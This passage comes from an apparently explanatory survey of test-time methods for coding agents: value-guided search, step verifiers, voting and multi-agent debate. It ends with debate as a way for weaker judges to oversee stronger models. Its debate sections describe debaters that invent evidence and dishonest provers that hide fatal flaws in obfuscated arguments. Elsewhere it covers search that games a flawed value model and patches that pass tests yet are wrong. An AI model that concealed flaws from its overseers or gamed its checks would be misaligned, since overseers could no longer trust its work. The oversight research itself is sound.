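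In the experiments, λ = 0.7 gave the highest success rate, ahead of both extremes. Heavy discounting hurt performance. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, a success 20 steps away counts for only 0.36, so the value model scores quick submissions higher. The agent tended to skip steps such as reproducing the issue or testing the fix.

### What lookahead and selection gained

Zainullina and colleagues ran most of their tests on 50 random problems from SWE-bench Verified, with four sampled actions per step. If an attempt ended without a submission, often because the agent ran out of context, the agent could start again up to ten times.

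| Method | Qwen agent | GPT-4o agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 22.8% | 22.0% |
| Lookahead | 32.4% | 29.2% |
| Selection among 5 attempts | 32.3% | 34.0% |
| Selection among 10 attempts | 37.6% | not tested |
| Lookahead and selection among 5 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Lookahead and selection among 10 | 44.1% | not tested |

Each method helped on its own, and combining them nearly doubled the success rate. Lookahead also raised the share of problems that the Qwen agent solved at least once in 15 attempts from 54% to 62%, so it helped the agent solve new problems as well as making it more consistent on those it could already solve.

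On all 500 problems, the Qwen agent reached 40.8% with eight actions per step and selection among 15 attempts, the best result for an open-weight model at the time. This was lower than the 44.1% on the 50 problems, despite the extra computation. Those 50 may have been slightly easier than average, and the settings probably suited them, because Zainullina and colleagues seem to have tuned the method on them.

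The reported standard error for the 44.1% is 0.05 points. It reflects variation across ten runs with different random seeds on one fixed set of 50 problems, not the uncertainty from the choice of problems. That uncertainty could bring the standard error to as much as seven points, so another random set of 50 could easily give a result several points higher or lower. Comparisons between methods are more reliable than the scores, since every method was tested on the same problems.

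The agent did better with a larger value model. Without the extra attempts, the Qwen agent solved 16.2% alone, 21.0% with a value model based on Llama 3.1 8B and 26.8% with the 70B version. Sampling more actions per step helped only up to K = 8.

### Value hacking

A search that always takes the action with the highest estimate tends to pick actions that the value model overrates. Suppose four actions each have a 20% chance of success, but the model's estimates are 10%, 15%, 20% and 35%. The search picks the last one, though it is no better than the others. Sampling more actions makes a large overestimate more likely.

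Zainullina and colleagues call this *value hacking*, and they observed it with both agents. Failed trajectories received higher average values with lookahead than without it. This also makes the final selection harder, because the same value model is used both to help steer the attempts and to reject the failed ones.

To remedy this, they propose collecting the failed trajectories that guided search produces, training the value model on them, and repeating this several times, but they did not test it. They also expect a value model trained this way to benefit from more than eight actions per step, which is plausible because the search would have fewer errors to exploit. But each round requires many new attempts, and the search may still find new errors in the value model after each one.

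### Scoring steps against a rubric

A single number for success gives a value model little information about why a step was good. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds a rubric for each issue. A model writes criteria such as which functions the agent should examine, what kind of edit it should make, and how many steps it should need. A scoring model then rates, from 0 to 1, how well a trajectory meets them. The scoring model was trained on pairs of finished trajectories. In each pair, either one trajectory passed the tests and the other failed, or another model preferred one of them under the rubric.

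While the agent works, SWE-TRACE samples several possible next actions, adds each to the unfinished trajectory, and scores each result. In its fastest form, it executes only the action with the highest score. The scores measure how closely the work follows the rubric, not how often the agent would succeed, so they are not action-values. The scorer was also trained on finished trajectories, so it may not rank unfinished ones well.

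Even so, it worked well on SWE-bench Verified:

| Model and method | Resolved | Minutes per issue | Commands executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, one attempt | 38.9% | 18.7 | 67 |
| 4B, several full attempts | 40.2% | 54.1 | 376 |
| 4B, SWE-TRACE's guided search | 40.7% | 31.6 | 119 |
| 30B, one attempt | 63.5% | 22.4 | 70 |
| 30B, several full attempts | 69.9% | 63.8 | 392 |
| 30B, SWE-TRACE's guided search | 71.2% | 36.5 | 128 |

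With the larger model, guided search took 43% less time than several full attempts and resolved slightly more issues. The time saving is more convincing, because a lead of 1.3 points on 500 issues could be chance. The model that writes the rubrics is given a test suite, and if that suite contained the hidden tests, the rubric could reveal part of the solution and make the scores too favorable. Han and colleagues state that the model writes the rubric without knowing the answer.

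Step-level scoring has also failed to help. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5 mini, *SWE-Shepherd* (2026) found that a trained scorer lowered the share of tasks resolved from 57% to 51% and raised the average cost from $0.029 to $0.053. The drop is small enough to be chance. The agent also took fewer steps, so the scorer may have favored actions that looked like progress but led to worse patches. SWE-Search resolved 31% of the same tasks at an average cost of $0.274, more than nine times that of the plain agent.

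### Prompting a stronger model to choose

Bhandari and colleagues replaced the trained value model with a strong general model, prompted to pick the next action from a list. They tested Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in this role on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Averaged over these two models, choosing among four actions raised K2-Horizon-375B's success rate from 73.3% to 77.9%, and choosing among eight raised it to 76.7%. The smaller Qwen3.6-35B's rate rose from 47.5% to 52.8% with four actions and 55.2% with eight.

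The guided agents finished in 40% to 50% fewer turns. The choosing models chose actions that edited files or ran tests more often than ones that only read files, and they avoided repeating failed commands. But each attempt generated 3.6 to 8.7 times as many output tokens, counting all the sampled actions and the choosing model's text.

A more basic objection is that the models that made the choices each score above 80% on this benchmark when they do the tasks themselves, so a developer with access to them would usually do better to let them do the work. The method makes more sense if a much cheaper model can make the choices.

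### Checking only some steps

At many steps, an agent doesn't need to choose between alternatives. If it is about to open the file named in the issue, sampling three alternatives takes more computation and probably doesn't help. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with 4 billion parameters to decide when a choice is worthwhile. The model first scores the action that the agent proposes. If the score is above a threshold, the agent takes that action. Otherwise the agent samples alternatives, the model scores them all, and the agent executes the best one.

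The training data came from 500 successful trajectories by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. At each step, weaker and stronger models proposed five actions. Zou and colleagues removed near-duplicates, ran the remaining actions to see the results, and had GPT-5.6 score them with a rubric. The small model therefore learned to predict GPT-5.6's judgment of an action, including how the action would turn out, before the agent runs it.

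| Method | MiniMax-M2.7 resolved | Cost | DeepSeek V4 Flash resolved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 75.5% | 1.00× | 72.6% | 1.00× |
| Best of three full attempts, picked by the agent's model | 75.9% | 3.50× | 74.3% | 4.19× |
| Every step, agent's model chooses | 75.3% | 3.35× | 72.7% | 3.99× |
| Every step, 4B model chooses | 76.4% | 2.26× | 72.5% | 2.03× |
| Some steps, 4B model before training | 76.9% | 1.20× | 73.6% | 1.17× |
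| Some steps, trained SWE-VERIFIER | 77.2% | 1.09× | 74.3% | 1.13× |

These results are on the full SWE-bench Verified, where the trained verifier compared alternatives at fewer than 4% of steps. The low cost is the clearest advantage, though the calculation leaves out the small model's own computation. The 1.7-point gain on MiniMax is not much larger than the ±1.4 points Zou and colleagues report for the agent without a verifier, but a similar gain on DeepSeek, whose actions were not in the training data, makes chance a less likely explanation. Training the 4B model added only 0.3 points on MiniMax and 0.7 on DeepSeek, so most of the improvement came from checking selectively.

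The table also shows that choosing among three actions at every step at least doubled the cost, even with a free verifier and shorter attempts. This casts doubt on a claim by Zainullina and colleagues that lookahead adds little to the cost. They argue that sampling K actions multiplies only the output tokens, while most of the cost of a long attempt comes from input tokens.

Checking more often could make results worse. On a subset of 202 tasks, the agent resolved 72.3% when one version of the trained verifier compared alternatives at 0.5% of steps, but 67.2% when it did so at every step. Without the verifier, the agent resolved 68.5%. Zou and colleagues suggest that the verifier had trained on clearly different actions and did poorly on the similar ones that a single agent proposes. Value hacking could also contribute, since every comparison is another chance to pick an overrated action.

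An earlier trial by Zou and colleagues compared checking at different stages of an attempt. Checking only the final steps gave 76.6%, checking the exploration stage gave 76.0%, and checking every fifth step gave 75.0%. These were single runs, so the ranking is uncertain. The ranking seems to conflict with Shen and colleagues' finding that agents usually lose their best chance early, but both could be true if early mistakes do more damage and are hard to recognize. A file search that leads to the wrong class looks much like one that leads to the right class, whereas a verifier can detect when an agent is about to submit without running the tests.

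The agent also has to keep working normally during the search. The share of tasks it resolved fell to about 70% when Zou and colleagues told it that a verifier would choose among its actions and asked it for diverse proposals.

### Using agreement instead of a verifier

Another approach, which requires no value model, is to sample several actions and take the most common one. It works badly when actions with the same purpose can be worded differently. For example, three differently worded searches for `kernS` might get one vote each and lose to a bad edit that gets two. In tests on websites, *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) found that voting among 20 actions lowered the success rate on one benchmark from 22.6% to 15.1%, probably because similar actions split the vote.

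As with the leap-year programs, voting can't correct a mistake that most of the samples share. If an agent opens the right file 40% of the time and the same wrong file 60% of the time, a majority vote among 11 samples picks the right file only about 25% of the time. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) makes the general point that voting removes random variation but not systematic error.

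*Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (Chen, Nian and colleagues, 2026) presents Risa, a system that uses agreement between samples only at certain points. It works with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many specialized subnetworks. Risa treats two actions as similar if the model used the same subnetworks to produce them, even if their text differs. It samples 16 actions per step. While the agent is exploring, Risa picks the action least like its recent ones, so that the agent doesn't keep repeating itself. When several of the sampled actions write code, Risa favors one that resembles the others. After four attempts, it submits the patch that agrees most with the rest.

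Across six settings of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, this final choice resolved an average of 48.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 44.9% for a random pick from the same attempts. Choosing only by comparing which lines the patches changed resolved 48.0%, so the internal signals added almost nothing to the final choice. In a smaller test of the whole system on 200 tasks, Risa resolved 50.5%, compared with 45.4% for unguided attempts with a random final pick. That gain of about five points took a lot of computation, because Risa sampled 16 actions at every step of four attempts.

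A model's confidence is another signal that requires no verifier. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (Kong, Hui and colleagues, 2026) found that gpt-oss-120b was slightly more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones on contest problems it usually failed. Favoring answers whose reasoning starts uncertain and ends confident raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 65.7% to 69.7%.

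Disagreement may be more useful for deciding where to use extra computation. *EGSS* (2026) measures how uncertain an agent is about which tool to use next. If the agent would almost always open a file, the uncertainty is near zero. If it is about equally likely to choose either of two tools, the uncertainty is high. Uncertainty is near zero at most steps in SWE-bench attempts, so a system can take extra samples only at the few steps where it is higher.

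A system can also use agreement between runs to decide when not to answer. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran agents three times on each task and found that a majority vote added at most two points of accuracy, because an early wrong action often led to the same wrong answer again. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but left around 40% of the tasks unanswered.

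## Does debate among models pick better code?

A majority vote uses the models' answers but not their reasons. In a debate, each model reads the other models' answers and reasons before giving its final answer. If only one of five models notices that a patch gives `kern` an arbitrary value, that model will probably be outvoted, but in a debate its objection might change the other four answers.

### Two procedures with one name

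"Debate" can mean two things. In one procedure, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own until they agree or take a vote. In the other, models defend opposing answers before a judge, often so that a weaker judge can supervise stronger models. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* and found both definitions in use. They warn that a debate involves about a dozen design choices, such as which models read which answers and how the debate ends, so results are hard to compare when papers don't report them.

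Most systems in which models debate code fall between the two. The models criticize and revise the code, but another model often picks or writes the final version. That model is usually as strong as the debaters, and the aim is to produce a better patch.

### Debating finished patches

SWE-Search's tree search ends with up to five finished patches. Five agents then argue for and against them over three rounds, and a judge picks one. Antoniades and colleagues compared this with submitting the patch whose trajectory had the highest average value estimate. When at least one patch was correct, the debate picked a correct one 84% of the time, compared with 73% for the value estimates, averaged over five models. Only GPT-4o mini did worse with the debate.

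On average, the search found a correct patch for about a quarter of the 300 issues, so 11 points amounts to roughly eight issues per model. SWE-Search as a whole resolved about 15 more issues than its baseline, so more than half of that gain may come from the final choice rather than the tree search.

It is less clear that the arguing helped. A value estimate rates one trajectory at a time, and the average includes early steps, such as file searches, that reveal little about the finished patch. The debate compares the patches directly and uses much more computation to choose. Antoniades and colleagues partly credit direct comparison, which they found most useful when patches had similar scores but differed in their details. Their main results don't include a control in which one model reads all five patches and picks one, or in which five models do so independently and vote. They also don't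 report how often a random pick would have been correct, which could be often if several patches were correct.

### Debating where the fault lies

In *SWE-Debate*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) moved the debate earlier, before the system writes a patch. One of their examples is a Django bug that stopped users from replacing an automatically generated method with their own. An agent working alone searched for the method's name and tried to fix the code it found. But the fault was in a different file, where Django overwrote the user's method while setting up the class. The fix was to check first whether the class already had such a method.

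SWE-Debate works as follows:

1. A model picks out five names in the issue that match functions, classes or other parts of the code. The system follows calls, imports and inheritance from there to build up to 20 chains of related code, each a possible path from the fault to the symptom.
2. The system keeps the longest chain and the five that differ most. Agents rank these six, and the chain with the most support wins.
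3. Five agents each write a plan for changing the code in that chain, read the other plans and revise their own. Another agent merges the results into one plan.
4. SWE-Search's tree search starts from the plan and writes the patch.

With DeepSeek-V3, the system resolved 41.4% of SWE-bench Verified. Li and colleagues then removed one part at a time:

| Version | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|
| Full system | 41.4% |
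| Without the debate | 37.2% |
| Without the plan | 35.4% |
| With only one chain | 31.4% |
| SWE-Search alone | 35.4% |

Having several possible locations to choose from mattered more than debating them. With only one chain, the system did worse than plain SWE-Search, probably because starting a search in the wrong place is worse than starting without a suggested location. Removing the debate lowered the score by 4.2 points, or 21 issues. That difference is about 1.4 standard errors if the two runs are treated as independent samples, so it could be due to chance. Removing the debate also removed many model calls, which may explain part of the drop.

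SWE-Debate beat two ordinary agents using the same model, SWE-agent and OpenHands, by 2.6 points. It ran no tests, because Li and colleagues couldn't get their test environment to work. Its lead was much larger in finding the right files, which it did for 81.7% of issues on SWE-bench Lite, compared with 67.0% for SWE-agent. The two comparisons use different sets of issues, but they suggest that many patches still fail after the agent has found the right file.

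### Arguing with tests

A critic that only writes prose can be wrong without anybody noticing. *DebateCoder* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025) has the critics write tests. Two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, each write a program for a contest problem and repair it using the sample tests. Each then reads the other's program and writes an input that should make that program fail. The system runs both programs on that input, and each model compares the two outputs and the two programs before revising its own. There is no judge, and the models have to work out which output is right, as they do in S\*.

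On one problem, debaters without tests argued about running time and missed an error in how the program handled its input. In DebateCoder, a test with the list 2, 1, 1, 2 exposed the error.

The main test used 300 problems from APPS, a set of programming problems:

| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 120 | 74 |
| Debate with a moderator, no tests | 131 | 89 |
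| One model revising its own program | 146 | 100 |
| DebateCoder | 153 | 108 |

Both models improved a lot, but most of the improvement didn't require an opponent. A model revising its own work solved seven or eight fewer problems than DebateCoder. On the introductory problems, Claude also improved before any debate. Its first programs passed 65% of the tests on average, and repairs based on the sample tests raised this to 73%. The first round of debate raised it to 78%, and all later rounds together added one more point.

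Even the lead of seven or eight problems is doubtful. DebateCoder uses half of the benchmark's tests to decide when to stop and whether to keep a revision, but a developer with a new problem doesn't have those tests. Chen and colleagues also ran each method three times and reported the best result, which favors methods whose results vary more.

### Arguing from a recorded run

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Guessing to Seeing*, gave the debaters a record of what the program did. Their system, TraceRepair, adds logging statements to the faulty function and runs the failing test to produce a *trace*, a list of the values that important variables took. In one Java library, a function meant to skip ten bytes of a file skipped none. A model given only the code attributed the bug to a line of subtraction. The trace showed that the loop had ended before reaching that line, because an earlier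 call had returned 0. The right fix was to read the bytes when skipping them failed.

Three agents then propose patches. One looks for missing safety checks, one follows the error back to its cause, and one compares the code with its documentation. The system accepts the first patch that passes the tests. If none passes, the agents criticize each other's failed patches, using the trace and the test results, and try again for up to three rounds. If they still fail, a judge writes a final patch.

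With DeepSeek-V3.2, TraceRepair correctly fixed 392 of 673 bugs in Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, though it had the advantage of being given the exact faulty line. It had fixed 326 of them before any debate. The three rounds added 33, 21 and 8 more, and the judge added 4. Wu and colleagues also tested the debate and the traces separately on 255 bugs that each involve a single function:

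| Correct fixes | Without traces | With traces |
|---|---|---|
| Without debate | 102 | 158 |
| With debate | 154 | 177 |

Debate added 52 fixes without traces but only 19 with them. Debate and traces seem to fix many of the same bugs, and a trace, which is a log of one failed run, presumably takes much less compute than a debate among three models. The figure of 52 also overstates the effect of arguing, because each round of debate is another attempt at the bug with new test results.

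TraceRepair uses debate to repair failed patches, and its only verifier is the test suite. The system immediately accepts any patch that passes the tests, so the debate can't catch a passing patch that is wrong. Two of the researchers checked every passing patch by hand and found that 60 of 452, or 13%, were wrong.

### Why similar models miss the same errors

DebateCoder's results got worse when Chen and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with a second copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though Claude is much better at programming. This is probably because two copies of a model have the same blind spots. Random sampling varies their wording and some of their choices, but they have the same weights, so a misconception learned in training affects both and neither will flag it. Models from different companies differ more, but they also train on much of the same public code.

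Suppose two reviewers each misjudge 20 patches out of 100, and a perfect debate between them always settles on the right answer when either reviewer has it. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 4 patches, so the debate would remove 80% of the errors. If they both misjudge the same 14 patches, it would remove only 30%.

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) measured this ceiling for pairs of models that looked for mistakes in GPT-4's answers on tasks such as fact-checking. A perfect debate would have removed between 18% and 77% of the errors, depending on the pair and the task, and pairs from different companies tended to have more to gain. None of those tasks involved code, but in SWE-Search the other four models together resolved 33 issues that GPT-4o did not, which suggests that models differ on code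 as well. A second run of GPT-4o would probably have resolved some of those issues too.

SWE-Debate and TraceRepair each run several agents on one model and give them different instructions, which can make the agents look in different places. TraceRepair produced 6 to 11 fewer fixes when any one of its three roles was removed. But the instructions can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

### Debate against a vote

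A majority vote is a hard baseline for debate to beat. If three of five models start with the right answer, and in each round every model adopts one of the five current answers at random, the expected number of right answers stays at three (5 × 3/5). If the rounds continue until all five models agree, they agree on the right answer 60% of the time, whereas a majority vote before the debate would always have been right. Debate of this kind produces agreement without improving accuracy. It can do better only if right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones.

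Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, start from an earlier proof of this kind and ask what else a debate needs. Their central quantity is *recoverable headroom*, the share of questions on which at least one model starts with the right answer but the majority is wrong. The gain from debate over an initial vote is then

gain = headroom recovered + right answers that nobody had at first − right majorities that the debate overturns

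Suppose a majority vote is right on 70 out of 100 questions, and a minority has the right answer on another 15. If debate leads the models to the right answer on 6 of those 15 and on one question that no model had right, but changes 4 of the 70 right answers to wrong ones, accuracy rises by 3 points, from 70% to 73%.

Zhao and colleagues tested two small models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, on mathematics, science and other exam questions. They compared a vote among 20 samples with a debate among four agents that had a similar budget. Debate raised Qwen's average accuracy over eight sets of questions from 71.6% to 74.8%, and OLMo's from 58.2% to 60.1%. Most of Qwen's gain came from a set of 60 questions on moral scenarios, where its score rose from 30% to 50%. Its average gain on the other seven sets was 0.8 points. OLMo did better with debate on four sets and worse on four. Both models did better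 with the vote on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems.

Another of their experiments includes a control that SWE-Search lacks, because it tests the same final step with and without debate. In that step, a model judges the answers after a vote. This raised accuracy only from 76.1% to 76.5% without debate, but accuracy reached 78.5% when the step followed three rounds of debate. The debate itself therefore added about two points, though it took several times as many model calls.

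The models also responded to the quality of an argument. Zhao and colleagues took correct and incorrect reasoning, removed every mention of the answer, and matched the two for length. Correct reasoning moved both models further toward the right answer than incorrect reasoning did. But debate also eliminated some right answers. In one setup with Qwen, the share of questions for which at least one of the four agents had the right answer fell from 84.0% before the debate to 76.3% after five rounds. By then the agents almost always agreed, and the vote was right 76.3% of the time, up from 72.3%.

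Debate worked slightly better when the agents were more varied. Zhao and colleagues made slightly altered copies of each model by adding random noise to its weights, then chose four that tended to answer different questions correctly. In five runs, this raised average accuracy by one to two points over ordinary debate.

These results may not carry over to code. Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so a voting method first has to group programs by behavior, as AlphaCode did. Running the programs also gives debaters evidence that doesn't depend on how many of them agree. Debates that use tests or traces should therefore be more likely to beat a vote than debates that rely on reasoning alone.

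### When debaters try to win, or to agree

The instructions that debaters receive can matter more than whether they debate. In their experiments on GPT-4's mistakes, Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of debate. Competitive debaters defend opposite verdicts and try to persuade the judge. Consensus-seeking debaters revise their answers until they agree. Collaborative debaters, which Chen and colleagues propose, add missing evidence, concede correct points and give exact quotations that the system checks. The model listed first in each pair was also the judge, and the figures are averages over ten runs:

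| Pair | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o mini and Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

The scores are F2, a version of F1 that gives recall more weight than precision. Competitive debate did badly with every pair. Its debaters invented evidence and made overconfident claims, and the judge missed many real mistakes. Consensus-seeking debaters tended to repeat each other, and a strong model often gave up a correct answer to agree with a weak one. Collaborative debate scored 2.1 to 2.6 points higher than the stronger model alone in three of the four rows.

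A reviewer that calls every answer wrong can still score well on F2. If 60% of the answers contained a mistake, it would score 88. In a single run with GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, the collaborative method beat the better model alone by 4.1 points on F2 but only 1.4 on F1, so some of its advantage may come from flagging more answers.

Extra computation doesn't seem to explain collaborative debate's advantage, since it beat a vote among 14 samples from either GPT-4o mini or Llama using the same number of tokens. A vote that combined samples from both models leveled off at about 82 with 28 calls. Debate added little on GSM8K, which consists of school math problems. With 16 calls, a vote among answers from a small Qwen model alone scored 90.8%, collaborative debate scored 90.6%, and competitive debate scored only 56.4%.

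Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. A competitive debater gains from winning whether or not it is right, so the debate can settle into a pattern where the arguments give no information about the answer. This is a worst case, and they acknowledge that other studies have found competitive debate informative.

### Skipping the debate

Debate is unnecessary when the models would get a task right anyway, so *confidence gating* skips it when they report high confidence in their answers. *Adaptive Confidence Gating in Multi-Agent Collaboration for Efficient and Optimized Code Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called DebateCoder, which is unrelated to the system of the same name that debates with tests. Its three agents, a user, an architect and a tester, all run on Pangu-1B, a very small model. Each agent writes a plan for the program and rates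 its confidence in that plan. The system skips the debate if the average confidence is above 95%.

The system solved 70.1% of HumanEval, compared with 59.1% for the model alone and 61.6% for MapCoder, an earlier system with several agents. It made 8.1 model calls per problem, 35% fewer than MapCoder's 12.5. But each call was longer because the agents read one another's plans. The system used about 29,700 input tokens per problem, three times as many as MapCoder, and slightly more output tokens, so it may well cost more to run. Zhang and colleagues didn't test their system without the gate, so the 35% can't be attributed to gating. Adding debate to a version that already had a reviewer and a debugger raised the score by only about three percentage points, or five of the 164 problems.

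Confidence is also an unreliable way to decide when to hold a debate on hard problems, where Kong and colleagues found that a model can be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. The collaborative method uses agreement instead, skipping the debate when both models give the same verdict at the start. The models disagreed on roughly 25% to 40% of the answers, so this avoids most debates, but it also skips the debate whenever both models make the same mistake.

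## Can a weaker judge use debate to catch a stronger model's bugs?

The models in those debates were mostly of similar strength. Code is harder to verify when the judge is weaker than the model that wrote it, as a person may be when reviewing a large change to unfamiliar software. Such a judge couldn't have written the correct program and may not fully understand the one it has to approve. Proponents of debate hope the judge can still settle a dispute between two stronger models.

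### One flaw is enough

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two models to argue before a human judge, who decides which of them gave the most useful true information. The case for this breaks down into five premises:

1. A judge can recognize some facts that it couldn't have discovered. Somebody who would never have found a bug can still see that a program printed 7 when the right answer was 5.
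2. One flaw is enough to reject an answer. The critic doesn't have to rebut everything the proposer says, and the judge doesn't have to understand the rest of the program.
3. If the debaters disagree about a flaw, they can narrow the dispute to smaller and smaller claims until the judge can check one directly.
4. It is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues call this their central claim, and say that only experiments can show whether it holds in a particular setting.
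5. One debater's gain is the other's loss. A proposer that expects a capable critic therefore does best by giving an answer with no flaws to find.

If all five hold, the judge can reject wrong answers to questions it couldn't have answered itself.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses a pull request to illustrate how debate narrows a disagreement. The critic says that a function returns the wrong value on some input. The proposer traces the function to show that the value is right. The critic disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library, and the proposer cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge then only has to look up which version is installed.

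In the mathematical version of this argument, the judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If two debaters with unlimited computing power play perfectly, this judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, a proposer might misstate how many primes there are below a million. When it splits its total into a count for each half of the range, at least one count must be wrong, and the critic says which. After about 20 halvings, the dispute is about a single number, and the judge can test whether it is prime.

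Irving and colleagues tested debate on a small scale with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a neural network, saw only six pixels of each image and identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. But the debaters couldn't lie about a pixel, and the dishonest one had to commit to a wrong digit in advance. When it didn't have to commit, the honest debater won 74.4% of the time.

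### Flaws that nobody can find

In the prime example, the critic has to know which half of the range contains the error, but critics can't always locate an error. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the problem of *obfuscated arguments* and had no fix for it.

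Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with factoring. A fast test can show that the product of two huge primes isn't prime, but no known fast method on an ordinary computer finds its factors. A dishonest proposer can claim that the number is prime, split the possible factors into ranges, and say that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters can detect that this is false, but the critic has to say which range contains a factor, and it can't. If each round has ten claims and only one is false, the critic has a 10% chance of guessing the false one and a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing correctly three rounds in a row.

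Debates about code can partly avoid this problem, because a critic can show that a program is wrong by giving an input on which it visibly fails, without anyone having to find the faulty line. The problem remains when neither debater can find such an input, or when the judge doesn't know what the right output is.

An earlier protocol avoided obfuscation by making the proposer write out its whole argument in a form a person could check. For a pull request, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this written argument can be far too long to produce, even when the model's own computation is short.

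### Estimating instead of locating

*Prover-estimator debate*, the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, no longer requires the critic to find the flaw. In outline, it works like this:

1. The prover gives an answer and splits the argument for it into smaller claims.
2. The estimator assigns probabilities to those claims.
3. The prover picks one claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
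4. They repeat this on the chosen claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

The prover scores points in proportion to the estimator's error, and only if it correctly named the direction of that error. Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. The prover must pick one claim, most likely a true one, where the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01, so hiding a flaw earns it almost no points.

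Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average score low without using much more computation than the prover, as long as each argument has only a few subclaims. They also prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator, but only if its argument is *stable*. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies find this has a ρ of 4, because a quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it.

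Programs can be much less stable. If a program works only when all 20 of its parts work, ρ is 20, because a 1% chance of error in each part can add up to a 20% chance of failure. An honest prover's guaranteed score is 1 ÷ ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds. With three rounds, that is 1/256 for the drug claim and 1/160,000 for the program. The smaller this score is, the more computation the estimator needs to keep a dishonest prover below it, so the protocol loses its advantage over writing everything out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the prover supply many tests, so that the case for the code doesn't depend on any one of them.

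An honest prover loses if all its arguments are unstable, so the protocol tends to err by rejecting correct claims. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability. The results concern idealized players, and it is unclear how closely language models would follow those players' strategies.

### Earlier experiments

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews earlier debate experiments, which had mixed results. Debate helped most when the judge had to answer questions about a passage it couldn't see, partly because the debaters could quote evidence the judge lacked. The advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too. Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weak models judge stronger ones on mathematics, code and logic, and found smaller gains over consultancy, the baseline in which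 the judge hears only a proposer defending its answer.

Some of these studies also made consultancy look worse than it is by assigning the consultant a wrong answer to defend. In practice, a model would usually defend its own best answer, so the fair comparison is with a consultant that chooses which answer to defend.

### Five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues made that comparison on tasks where the judge could see everything. A stronger model writes an answer and defends it. In the debate condition, a second copy of the model acts as critic and agrees or disagrees with the answer, and then both copies give two rounds of speeches. A weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. Both debaters can win, unlike in Irving and colleagues' game, because the critic's goal is to be right about the answer.

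The experiments used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where a model has to infer a rule from a few colored grids and apply it to a new one. The stronger models solved between 61% and 74% of their tasks, and the judges solved between 13% and 65%. The scores below are macro-F1, which penalizes a judge for approving everything. The table gives the judge's score when it saw only the answer, and the critic's score for its own verdicts, both calculated from the published error counts. The last column compares debate with consultancy.

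| Stronger model and judge | Task | Judge alone | Critic | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.66 | 0.86 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.74 | 0.90 | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.62 | 0.74 | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.79 | 0.73 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.73 | 0.74 | −0.2 |

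Debate clearly helped three pairs, but only one of those gains was on code. The two logic gains are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals running from about 6 points to more than 20. The two small results are compatible with no effect, and a gain of more than about three to five points is unlikely in either.

Debate helped mainly by making judges approve fewer wrong answers. On code, the Qwen3.5-35B judge accepted about 61% of wrong programs after consultancy and still accepted 33% after debate, while it rejected about 5% of correct programs in both cases. The judge was therefore about 2.9 times as likely to approve a correct program as a wrong one after debate, compared with about 1.6 times after consultancy.

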